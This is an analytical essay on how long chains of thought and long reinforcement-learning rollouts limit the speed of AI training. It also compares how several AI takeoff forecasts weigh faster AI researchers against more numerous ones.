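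Asynchronous training can also favor easy problems. Short rollouts finish first, so the first batches may contain only short rollouts, and the model may learn a false connection between length and reward. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes fixing this by generating several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update, then filling each batch with a mixture of lengths. Discarding the oldest rollouts also favors easy problems, according to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), because harder problems tend to have longer rollouts.

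The best measurements for rollouts that last hours come from Alibaba. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *QwenGyre*, trained a model with 2.4 trillion weights to write whole software projects. It made 16 attempts at each one, and for 61% of the projects the longest attempt took at least four hours. They compared three ways of using the same GPUs for 48 updates:

| How the GPUs were divided | Time for 48 updates |
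|---|---|
| Fixed groups for generating and updating | 134.6 hours |
| All GPUs switching between the two together | 91.5 hours |
| Small groups switching as rollouts finished | 75.4 hours |

The fixed division, which is the usual form of asynchronous training, was the slowest because the GPUs reserved for updating were often idle. The fastest method updated the model every 94 minutes, and the model's score on a benchmark of such projects rose from 52.5% to 58.5%. Three days is a modest wait for that improvement, but it allowed only 48 updates.

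### Stopping long attempts early

A lab can also stop slow rollouts before they finish. The system in *TAILROLL* (2026) runs four attempts at each task and can stop the last one once the other three have finished. This cut generation time by 19% to 25% with no measured loss of reward, but rewards fell in another test, possibly because the system had stopped too many useful attempts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stopping early and similar methods help most in mathematics, where an early mistake often means the attempt will fail. In research, an attempt may take longer because the model is working on the hard part of the task.

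Pausing unfinished rollouts avoids throwing the work away. *APRIL* (2025) starts more rollouts than it needs, updates the model as soon as enough have finished, and resumes the others in the next step. *AgentMath* (2025) divides every rollout into short segments and reports that training became 2.2 to 2.5 times as fast. As with swapping weights, more than one version of the model produces the finished rollout. Pausing keeps a 28-hour rollout from delaying the others, but that rollout still takes as long to finish.

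All of these methods work best when a few rollouts are much slower than the rest. If every rollout takes a day, there are no short ones to use in the meantime. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this. With a smaller model, only 9.5% of projects took four hours or more, and letting small groups of GPUs switch separately was 1.36 to 1.47 times as fast as switching them all together. With the large model, many rollouts ran close to the time limit, and switching separately was only 1.21 times as fast.

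Rewards for partial progress let a lab learn something from an attempt that runs out of time. Wang and colleagues scored whatever the model had finished by the deadline. Partial rewards also make better use of completed rollouts. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, each with probability q of success, and gets 1 for success and 0 for failure. The chance that all eight get the same reward, leaving nothing to compare, is

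q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸

which is 43% if q is 10% and 66% if q is 5%. Mehta and colleagues instead rewarded the fraction of tests that a program passed, so that one failed attempt could still rank above another. They gave no reward at all if the program broke something that had worked before, since otherwise the model could have traded old features for new ones. Partial progress is harder to score in research, where half a proof may be worthless.

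### Fewer updates or shorter tasks

Larger batches give a more accurate estimate of how to change the weights, so the lab needs fewer updates. But the gain has a limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a formula in which one update with a batch of size b achieves a fraction

1 / (1 + c/b)

of what an unlimited batch would achieve, where c is the critical batch size. Going from a tenth of c to c makes each update 5.5 times as effective. Going from c to ten times c makes it only 1.8 times as effective, and beyond that almost nothing is left to gain. In reinforcement learning, a larger batch is also more likely to contain a very slow rollout.

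A lab may be able to avoid day-long rollouts by training on shorter tasks. Mehta and colleagues tested their model on SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 projects with time limits of up to ten hours, although its training had included no tasks that long. After training, the model completed five projects, up from one. Training also reduced the number of steps it needed on other tests. Interconnects similarly suspected that OpenAI's research assistant, Deep Research, had been trained on the separate skills that make up a long task rather than on the result of the whole task.

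This is encouraging for anyone who wants fast training, but four extra projects are weak evidence. Debugging probably works much the same way in short and long projects, but judging which research direction will produce results after a month may be a skill that models can't learn from short tasks.

### Pretraining has a minimum duration too

Before reinforcement learning, a model is pretrained to predict existing text. All the text is available from the start, so pretraining doesn't have to wait for rollouts, but each update still depends on the one before. Within an update, the computation has to go through the layers in order and then back through them in reverse order.

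Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated the shortest time a training update could take with unlimited GPUs. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications in each direction, and they allowed 9 microseconds for each multiplication, including communication. With 100 layers, an update takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds. About 2.2 billion updates fit in three months. With four million tokens per update and the usual ratio of 20 training tokens per weight, the largest possible run would use about 2 × 10³¹ arithmetic operations, roughly 200,000 times as many as the largest run at the time.

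The limit is proportional to the square of the run's duration, because a shorter run can process fewer tokens and must therefore also train a smaller model. A one-month run could use about 2 × 10³⁰ operations and a one-day run about 3 × 10²⁷. Long before reaching these limits, a lab would waste much of its GPUs' capacity on moving data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected this waste to start at around 10²⁸ operations for three-month runs. Larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers would raise both this threshold and the limit. Pretraining can therefore be sped up much more than reinforcement learning on day-long tasks can.

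### The time between model generations

At present, labs choose long training runs for economic reasons. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading models has grown by a factor of 1.4 per year since 2020 and will reach about nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a lab would do better to start later with newer chips and algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold and chips 1.35-fold per year, the best length is

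1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.71 years

or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's median estimate. If automated researchers made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the same formula would give 32 days. Even if the lab spent all of that time on reinforcement learning, 28-hour rollouts would allow only 28 rounds of feedback. Ten times the serial speed would allow 280.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how much retraining would slow a takeoff. In its median case, without retraining, the efficiency of AI software has to double five times for progress to become twice as fast. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, because training runs also have to become half as long to keep up. Progress still accelerates, but more slowly. The delay is larger if training runs are still long when AI takes over the research. In a simple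 simulation that began with a 100-day run, the takeoff lasted about 16 months, compared with 5 months without retraining. When the first run took 30 days, retraining roughly doubled the takeoff's length.

These estimates assume that a run needing half as much compute takes half as long. Forethought notes that retraining could cause a much longer delay if labs can't divide training among enough chips. Rollouts are a likely obstacle, because a lab that halves the compute by generating half as many rollouts per batch still has to wait for the slowest one. To halve the total wait, it needs to generate each chain twice as fast, make chains half as long, do half as many sequential updates, or train on rollouts generated about twice as many model versions ago.

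Labs don't have to start from scratch for every improvement, though. Interconnects expected them to run reinforcement learning for longer and release versions during the run, which would shorten the time between models even if the whole run took a year. The minimum time between models depends on how many sequential updates a model needs for tasks that take days, and the leading labs don't seem to have published that number. Beam's run took four weeks, but half of its rollouts finished within 12 minutes.

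## How takeoff models count fast researchers and many researchers

Most takeoff models have no term for how long a chain of thought takes. They count AI labor, usually as a number of copies, and differ in how much each extra copy adds. A few also specify a speed, but a forecaster can't use tokens per second to work out how long a task takes without knowing how many tokens it requires.

### One set of chips, two kinds of workforce

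*AI 2027* gives figures for how many AI researchers there are and how fast they work. To derive them, Dean imagined a chip designed for running models, with about 200 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 and 17.8 terabytes of memory. Each AI researcher is one stream of text from a model with ten trillion weights, which take up 5 terabytes at half a byte each. Dean's example starts with 1,000 of these chips.

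At one extreme, each chip runs the whole model by itself and holds as many streams as fit in its memory, which is 440 if the average stream has 20,000 tokens of context. To generate one token for every stream, the chip reads 5 terabytes of weights and 11 terabytes of context. It reads 720 terabytes per second, so each stream gets 45 tokens per second. Across all its chips, the lab has 440,000 AI researchers working at that speed.

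At the other extreme, groups of ten chips share the model, and each group serves only ten streams. A group reads 5.3 terabytes per token at 7,200 terabytes per second, so each stream gets about 1,350 tokens per second. The lab now has 1,000 AI researchers who each write 30 times as fast, but the chips produce only a fifteenth as many tokens in total.

The fast setting assumes that chips lose no time exchanging data, which is optimistic for a model with 250 layers. The speed would be about 1,130 tokens per second with the exchange times LIMINAL assumes for small groups of chips, and about 200 with Erdil's simple formula and hops of one microsecond.

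Dean guessed that a leading company would value speed and numbers about equally, and forecast settings between the two extremes for 2027:

| Quarter of 2027 | AI researchers | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speed at Dean's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 17 |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 22 |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 27 |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 32 |

The forecast's summary gives higher numbers for the end of the year, with about a million copies each running at 50 times human speed, or roughly 670 tokens per second. That is 2.6 times as many tokens in total as the table gives for the fourth quarter. The table shows quarterly averages, but its total output grows by only 40% to 70% per quarter, so the difference in dates explains only a small part of the gap. The hardware could support either version, because Dean expected the model to shrink to two trillion weights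 by then while the number of chips grew.

The first quarter of 2027 is less than a month away. At standard speed, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 write 54 and 62 tokens per second, about a quarter of the forecast speed. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode writes up to 750 tokens per second, which is more than three times the forecast speed and also exceeds the summary's figure of 50 times human speed. The hardware can therefore reach the forecast speeds, but that doesn't show that a company could run 300,000 researchers that fast. Companies may also run models internally at different speeds from those they sell.

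Changing the speeds in Dean's table wouldn't change the pace of research in *AI 2027*, because the forecasters estimated the speedup at each milestone separately. Dean also limited the AI researchers to 6% of the company's compute, because a larger number of them would have too little compute for experiments. Experiments use 35% of the company's compute by the end of 2027.

### Coding labor in the AI Futures Model

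The AI Futures Model, a forecast released in December 2025 by the group behind *AI 2027*, adds compute for experiments as a separate input. That change alone made the predicted date for AI fully automating coding about a year later.

The model combines human and AI coding labor, assuming that extra labor on one task only partly makes up for a shortage on another. AI labor is the compute that runs the automated coders, multiplied by an efficiency that rises as AI improves. The model then raises total coding labor to the power λ, the parallelization exponent, to get what the developers call serial labor. With their default λ of 0.5, 100 times as much coding labor yields 10 times as much serial labor.

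Serial labor and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the lab gets through:

X = [w·C^(0.65ρ) + (1 − w)·L^(λρ)]^(1/ρ)

Here C is experiment compute and L is coding labor, both relative to their starting values, and w is the weight on compute. The exponent 0.65 gives diminishing returns to compute. At the median estimate of ρ, −0.155, labor and compute are slight complements, so more of one can partly but never completely replace the other.

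Because ρ is negative, even unlimited labor gives only a finite gain. As L grows, L^(λρ) shrinks toward zero, and with compute fixed at its starting value, X approaches w^(1/ρ). The developers are very uncertain about this limit, with a 90% range from 2 to about 200. The table uses the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, 20, which makes w about 0.63. The table's last column shows what would happen if the whole increase came from faster thinking and the model didn't apply λ to speed.

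| Increase in coding labor | Experiments with λ = 0.5 | Experiments if it were all speed, without λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 100 times | 2.1 times | 3.9 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.9 times | 6.1 times |
| 1 million times | 6.1 times | 13 times |
| Unlimited | 20 times | 20 times |

Even a million times as much labor gets less than a third of the way to the limit, so steeply diminishing returns matter long before the limit does. By comparison, ten times the experiment compute would make the lab 2.5 times as productive with no extra labor.

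The actual model has no equivalent of the last column, because its equations treat twice as many coders the same as coders who are twice as fast. Both double L and so count as 1.4 times as much serial labor. This undervalues speed if λ is there because people working in parallel duplicate work and wait for each other, since one coder who thinks twice as fast has neither problem. When the model was released, one of its developers wrote that he wanted to think more about serial speed bottlenecks, and that the model assumed experiment compute would be the limit. Another agreed that the penalty for parallel work should ideally differ between humans and AIs, because AIs may coordinate better.

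The model then multiplies X by research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The limit on X doesn't restrict improvements in taste, which drive most of the fastest takeoffs. In 38% of simulations, better taste would be enough to make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last, even without more coding or compute. The model calculates taste from effective compute alone and doesn't account for thinking time. If an AI needs a week-long chain of thought to choose experiments well, the model counts the benefit of those choices without adding the week's delay.

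*Pseudocode for the model*, an undated outline of a different takeoff simulation, does track calendar time. Each experiment takes a certain number of weeks to design, program, run and analyze. Better AI shortens every step except the run, which only better monitoring can shorten. Each research team can run up to three experiments at once and starts preparing another when fewer than three are running.

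Suppose an experiment takes people four weeks to prepare, runs for three weeks, and takes another week to analyze, and a team can have three experiments in progress at once. The team can prepare the next experiment during a run, so it completes one every five weeks. If AI does the preparation and analysis ten times as fast, those steps take half a week, but the run still takes three. Each experiment then takes three and a half weeks, so with three in progress the team completes one about every eight days, or 4.3 times as often. Instant thinking would raise that to only 5 times, unless the team could run more experiments at once.

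### Automated work that never causes a delay

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 Kwa published a version with eight, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It describes progress in software as

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

where S is the efficiency of AI software, L is human labor, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ give the returns to labor and compute, and β determines how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

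People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI can do 90% of tasks, people have ten times as much time for each remaining task, and at 99% they have a hundred times as much. α is between about 0.1 and 0.35 in Kwa's ranges. At α = 0.2, automating 99% of tasks makes software progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be with no automation, given the same compute and starting software.

The speed and number of AI researchers don't appear in the formula, because Kwa assumes that automated tasks never delay the remaining work. On this assumption, AI does them either much faster than people in sequence, or somewhat faster with many copies in parallel. The assumption becomes harder to meet as automation advances. At 99% automation, AI has to finish 99 hours' worth of human work for every hour that people spend on the rest.

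That is easy if the AI tasks can run in parallel. If they alternate with the human tasks in strict sequence, the AI's working time adds to the total. An AI 24 times as fast as a person, like the one that used 100,000 tokens on an eight-hour task in an earlier example, needs just over four hours for those 99 hours of work. The lab then does 100 hours' worth of research in about five hours instead of one. Effective labor rises 20-fold instead of 100-fold, and with α = 0.2 the pace of progress rises 1.8-fold instead of 2.5-fold.

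Kwa chose the rule that tasks can't substitute for each other to be conservative. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a more general limit. If people still have to do a share 1 − f of the tasks, and σ measures how well work on some tasks can replace work on others, then research capacity can never exceed

L / (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ))

for σ below 1, however much effective compute the lab has. At σ = 0 this is Kwa's L / (1 − f). At σ = 0.5, automating 90% of tasks allows up to 100 times the original capacity instead of 10. As long as people have to do some of the work, neither faster AI researchers nor more of them can get past this limit.

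Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032, assuming compute keeps growing. In most simulations, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. Compute contributes more to that growth than labor does, partly because automation adds many parallel workers, which translate poorly into serial labor.

### Thirty times the copies or thirty times the speed

Of the takeoff models, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) most clearly separates the speed of AI researchers from their number. Its scenario starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast as a person, so together they do 900 times as much thinking as the researcher they replace.

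To estimate how much faster software would then improve, one of its methods uses the formula

pace of progress ∝ (speed × copies^λ)^α

with compute held constant. The exponent α, here 0.5, gives the returns to thinking when experiments get no extra compute. The parallelization exponent λ is 0.6 and applies only to the copies. Thirty times the speed therefore makes progress 30^0.5 = 5.5 times as fast, while 30 times the copies makes it 30^0.3 = 2.8 times as fast. Together, they make it 15 times as fast.

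A forecaster who didn't distinguish between copies and speed would get a different answer from the same 900-fold increase. Progress would be 7.7 times as fast if the increase came entirely from copies and 30 times as fast if it came entirely from speed.

Forethought also used surveys of AI researchers, which suggested factors of 10 to 28. It deliberately chose a low estimate, with a range of 2 to 32 and a median of 8. Doubling the factor makes the whole simulated takeoff twice as fast.

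After the first step, the simulation stops tracking speed separately. It converts every improvement in AI software, including faster thinking and better ideas, into an equally useful increase in the number of parallel copies. The pace of progress then depends on a single quantity, with an exponent of λ × α = 0.3. This conversion is fair if the forecaster uses the right rate. With λ at 0.6, doubling the speed should count as multiplying the number of copies by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2.

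Forethought estimates a roughly 60% chance that software improvements alone would pack more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that they would pack in more than ten. A version that allows for retraining gives nearly the same chances. Forethought assumes 30 times human speed as part of the scenario's definition, rather than deriving it from how fast models write or how long their chains of thought are.

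### When more labor can't replace compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, leave speed out from the start. The amount of AI labor in their model is the number of copies that the available compute can run:

L = H + A·K / c

Here H is the number of human researchers, A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the compute for running AI, and c is how much of it one AI researcher needs. Better algorithms mean more copies. The copies and the research compute then combine into research effort F, and algorithms improve according to

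dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ

where θ is a constant and φ describes how much harder or easier progress gets as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu asked when this feedback would make progress explosive with a fixed supply of chips. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, σ, and for σ = 1 also on γ, the weight of compute in research effort.

| Compute and labor | Condition for an explosion |
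|---|---|
| Complements (σ < 1) | φ > 1 |
| In between (σ = 1) | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Substitutes (σ > 1) | φ + λ > 1 |

If σ is above 1 and φ is 0.3, for example, an explosion requires λ to be above 0.7, so the penalty for working in parallel can determine whether one happens. If σ is below 1, λ doesn't affect whether an explosion happens, because compute limits research effort and neither more copies nor faster ones would help for long. An explosion would then require φ to be above 1, in which case human researchers could have caused one without any AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

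Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how compute per employee changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, as wages rose relative to the price of compute. They got 2.58, which means that labor can replace compute quite easily. But a lab developing larger models also needs larger experiments. When they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labor can't replace experiments at all.

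The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and for lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every lab always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. If the second version is right, thinking speed matters little in the long run because the lab is waiting for experiments anyway.

In these equations, λ is an exponent on the combined research effort, so it applies to compute as well as labor. In the AI Futures Model it applies only to coding labor, and in Forethought's first calculation only to the number of copies. A value of 0.6 therefore means something different in each, and a forecaster can't simply use an estimate from one model in another.

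### A ceiling on useful researchers

With an exponent below 1, each additional researcher adds less than the one before, but always adds something. With λ = 0.5, going from a million AI researchers to a hundred million still makes research ten times as productive, and a lab with enough chips could in principle make any discovery in an afternoon. Trammell considers this implausible. Two teams that write the same paper are no more useful than one, so extra researchers help only if someone can find different useful work for them and then combine the results.

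Trammell's alternative is that effective research input is whichever is scarcer:

effective input = min(research inputs, parallelization technology)

Parallelization technology includes anything that lets people or AIs divide work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Examples include agent teams and a simulator that lets engineers test several changes to a factory at once. If a lab's methods let it use at most 100,000 AI researchers productively, going from 50,000 to 100,000 helps as usual, but adding another 900,000 doesn't help until the methods improve.

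The effect of automating research with AI then depends on how quickly that ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research inputs, the result is the same as in the standard models. If it rises more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

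The ceiling may jump when AIs replace human researchers. New copies start with the same knowledge as the old ones, don't need years of training, and can share code and experiment logs directly. But today's copies also share the same biases, though Trammell expects developers to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones. The ceiling would still be finite after a large jump, and raising it further would itself take research.

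Serial speed fits naturally into this model, although Trammell doesn't give it a separate symbol. Once a lab has reached the ceiling, doubling the number of AI researchers has no effect, but making each one twice as fast still shortens every round of work that consists mostly of thinking.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, similarly concludes that a minimum generation time would limit how fast the whole feedback loop can run. The generation time is how long it takes for one improvement in AI to lead to the next. Suppose the first generation takes a year and doubles AI's abilities, and each later generation also doubles them but takes half as long as the one before. The times add up to two years, so in theory abilities become infinite at the end of the second year. If no generation can take less than a month, abilities stay finite and growth settles at one doubling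 a month.

Larger improvements alone can't make growth reach infinity in finite time. Abilities could grow tenfold in one month, a hundredfold in the next and a thousandfold in the one after, which is faster than exponential growth, and still be finite at every date. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Long chains of thought set a minimum generation time, because they take time both when AI researchers look for the next improvement and when the next model trains. Better software can lower that minimum, but it would have to keep lowering it in every generation for the generation time to approach zero.

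The result matters mainly for models that predict a singularity, a date at which growth becomes infinite on paper. Real abilities will never be infinite, and a doubling every month would still be extremely fast. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ran a simple simulation in which AI fully automates software research and does 5% of the work in other sectors. It produced a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Ord's argument is a reason to read such a date as a time of very rapid change rather than as a literal prediction.

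### Would a lab prefer speed or numbers?

None of these works compares Dean's two extremes by how much research they would produce. The following is a rough original calculation, which uses the part of Forethought's formula that covers labor:

value = speed × copies^λ

The fast setting has 30 times the speed, and the other has 440 times the copies. Fast researchers therefore produce 30 / 440^λ times as much:

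| λ | Value of 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second | Value of 440,000 copies at 45 | Better setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 1 | Fast |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1 | Fast |
| 0.56 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.3 | Many |
| 0.7 | 1 | 2.4 | Many |
| 1 | 1 | 14.7 | Many |

The AI Futures Model's default of 0.5 and Forethought's 0.6 fall on opposite sides of the value at which the two extremes tie. Both numbers are mostly guesswork, so nobody knows which extreme would be better. The choice may not matter much, because at those values neither extreme is more than 1.5 times as good as the other. If thinking has an exponent of 0.5 in research as a whole, as Forethought assumes, the pace of progress differs by at most 20%.

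A compromise between the two extremes works better than either. Suppose groups of ten chips still share the model, but each group serves 200 streams instead of ten. Each token then requires reading 5 terabytes of weights and 5 of context, so the lab gets 20,000 AI researchers at 720 tokens per second. With λ = 0.5, they are together worth 2.4 times as much as the 1,000 fast researchers and 3.4 times as much as the 440,000 slow ones. The compromise works better because going from ten streams per group to 200 gives the lab 20 times as many researchers for less than twice as much reading per token. This result supports Dean's choice of settings in the middle.

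These results depend on how quickly the chips can exchange data. If the fast setting reached 1,130 tokens per second, as it would with LIMINAL's exchange times, the λ at which the two settings tie would fall only from 0.56 to 0.53. At the 200 tokens per second that Erdil's formula gives, it would fall to 0.24, and the many slow researchers would come out well ahead at either model's λ.

Measuring λ directly would help more than refining the models that use it. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* warns that simply scaling up the number of researchers can overstate progress, because research is only partly parallelizable. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The time must be fixed because otherwise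 the results would mix the efficiency lost by working in parallel with the increasing difficulty of finding further improvements.

### Ten times as many tokens per task

Suppose research needs ten times as many tokens per task as a forecaster assumed, while the number of streams and their speed in tokens per second stay the same. Each AI researcher would then spend ten times as long thinking about each task. The table shows how this would affect each model, using the example values above.

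| Model | Effect of ten times as many tokens |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (Dean) | 17 times human speed becomes 1.7 times; milestones that require fast work come later |
| AI Futures Model, with 1,000 times the coding labor | Experiments rise 2.1-fold instead of 2.9-fold |
| *Pseudocode for the model*, with thinking at 10 times human speed | One experiment every five weeks instead of every eight days |
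| METR, with 99% automation | No change if AI tasks run in parallel; in strict sequence, progress is 1.2 times as fast instead of 1.8 |
| Forethought | Initial speedup of 4.8 instead of 15 |
| Whitfill and Wu, with σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6 | Half the pace at first; same condition for an explosion |
| Trammell, at the ceiling | Up to ten times as long for each round of work, whatever the number of copies |

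The same change thus slows research by anywhere from nothing to a factor of ten. The AI Futures Model shows a small effect because it treats the change as a loss of coders, who by assumption add little at the margin. Whitfill and Wu's equations also treat it as a loss of copies, since each human-equivalent researcher now needs ten times the compute. Forethought's formula treats it as a loss of speed, which divides the initial speedup by 3.2. In the simulation, the whole takeoff would take 3.2 times as long.

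In the comparison of Dean's settings, the fast and slow researchers would both produce a tenth as much, so the tie would stay at λ = 0.56. But longer chains also take up more memory. If the average context also grew tenfold, to 200,000 tokens, each chip in the slow setting would have room for only 44 streams, and the lab would have 44,000 slow researchers instead of 440,000, still at 45 tokens per second. The 1,000 fast researchers would only slow from 1,350 to 960 tokens per second. The tie would then move to λ = 0.81, so the fast setting would win at both 0.5 and 0.6. Designs that compress the context, or agents that work from short notes, would weaken this effect.

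To make up for the tenfold increase with copies alone, a lab would need 10^(1/λ) times as many, or 100 times at λ = 0.5 and 46 times at λ = 0.6. If it had already reached Trammell's ceiling, no number of copies would be enough. To make up for it with speed alone, the lab would need to run its models ten times as fast at any λ, and OpenAI's Ultrafast mode already offers speedups of up to 14 times. At current prices, though, each task would cost 30 times as much, because it would use ten times the tokens at three times the price per token.
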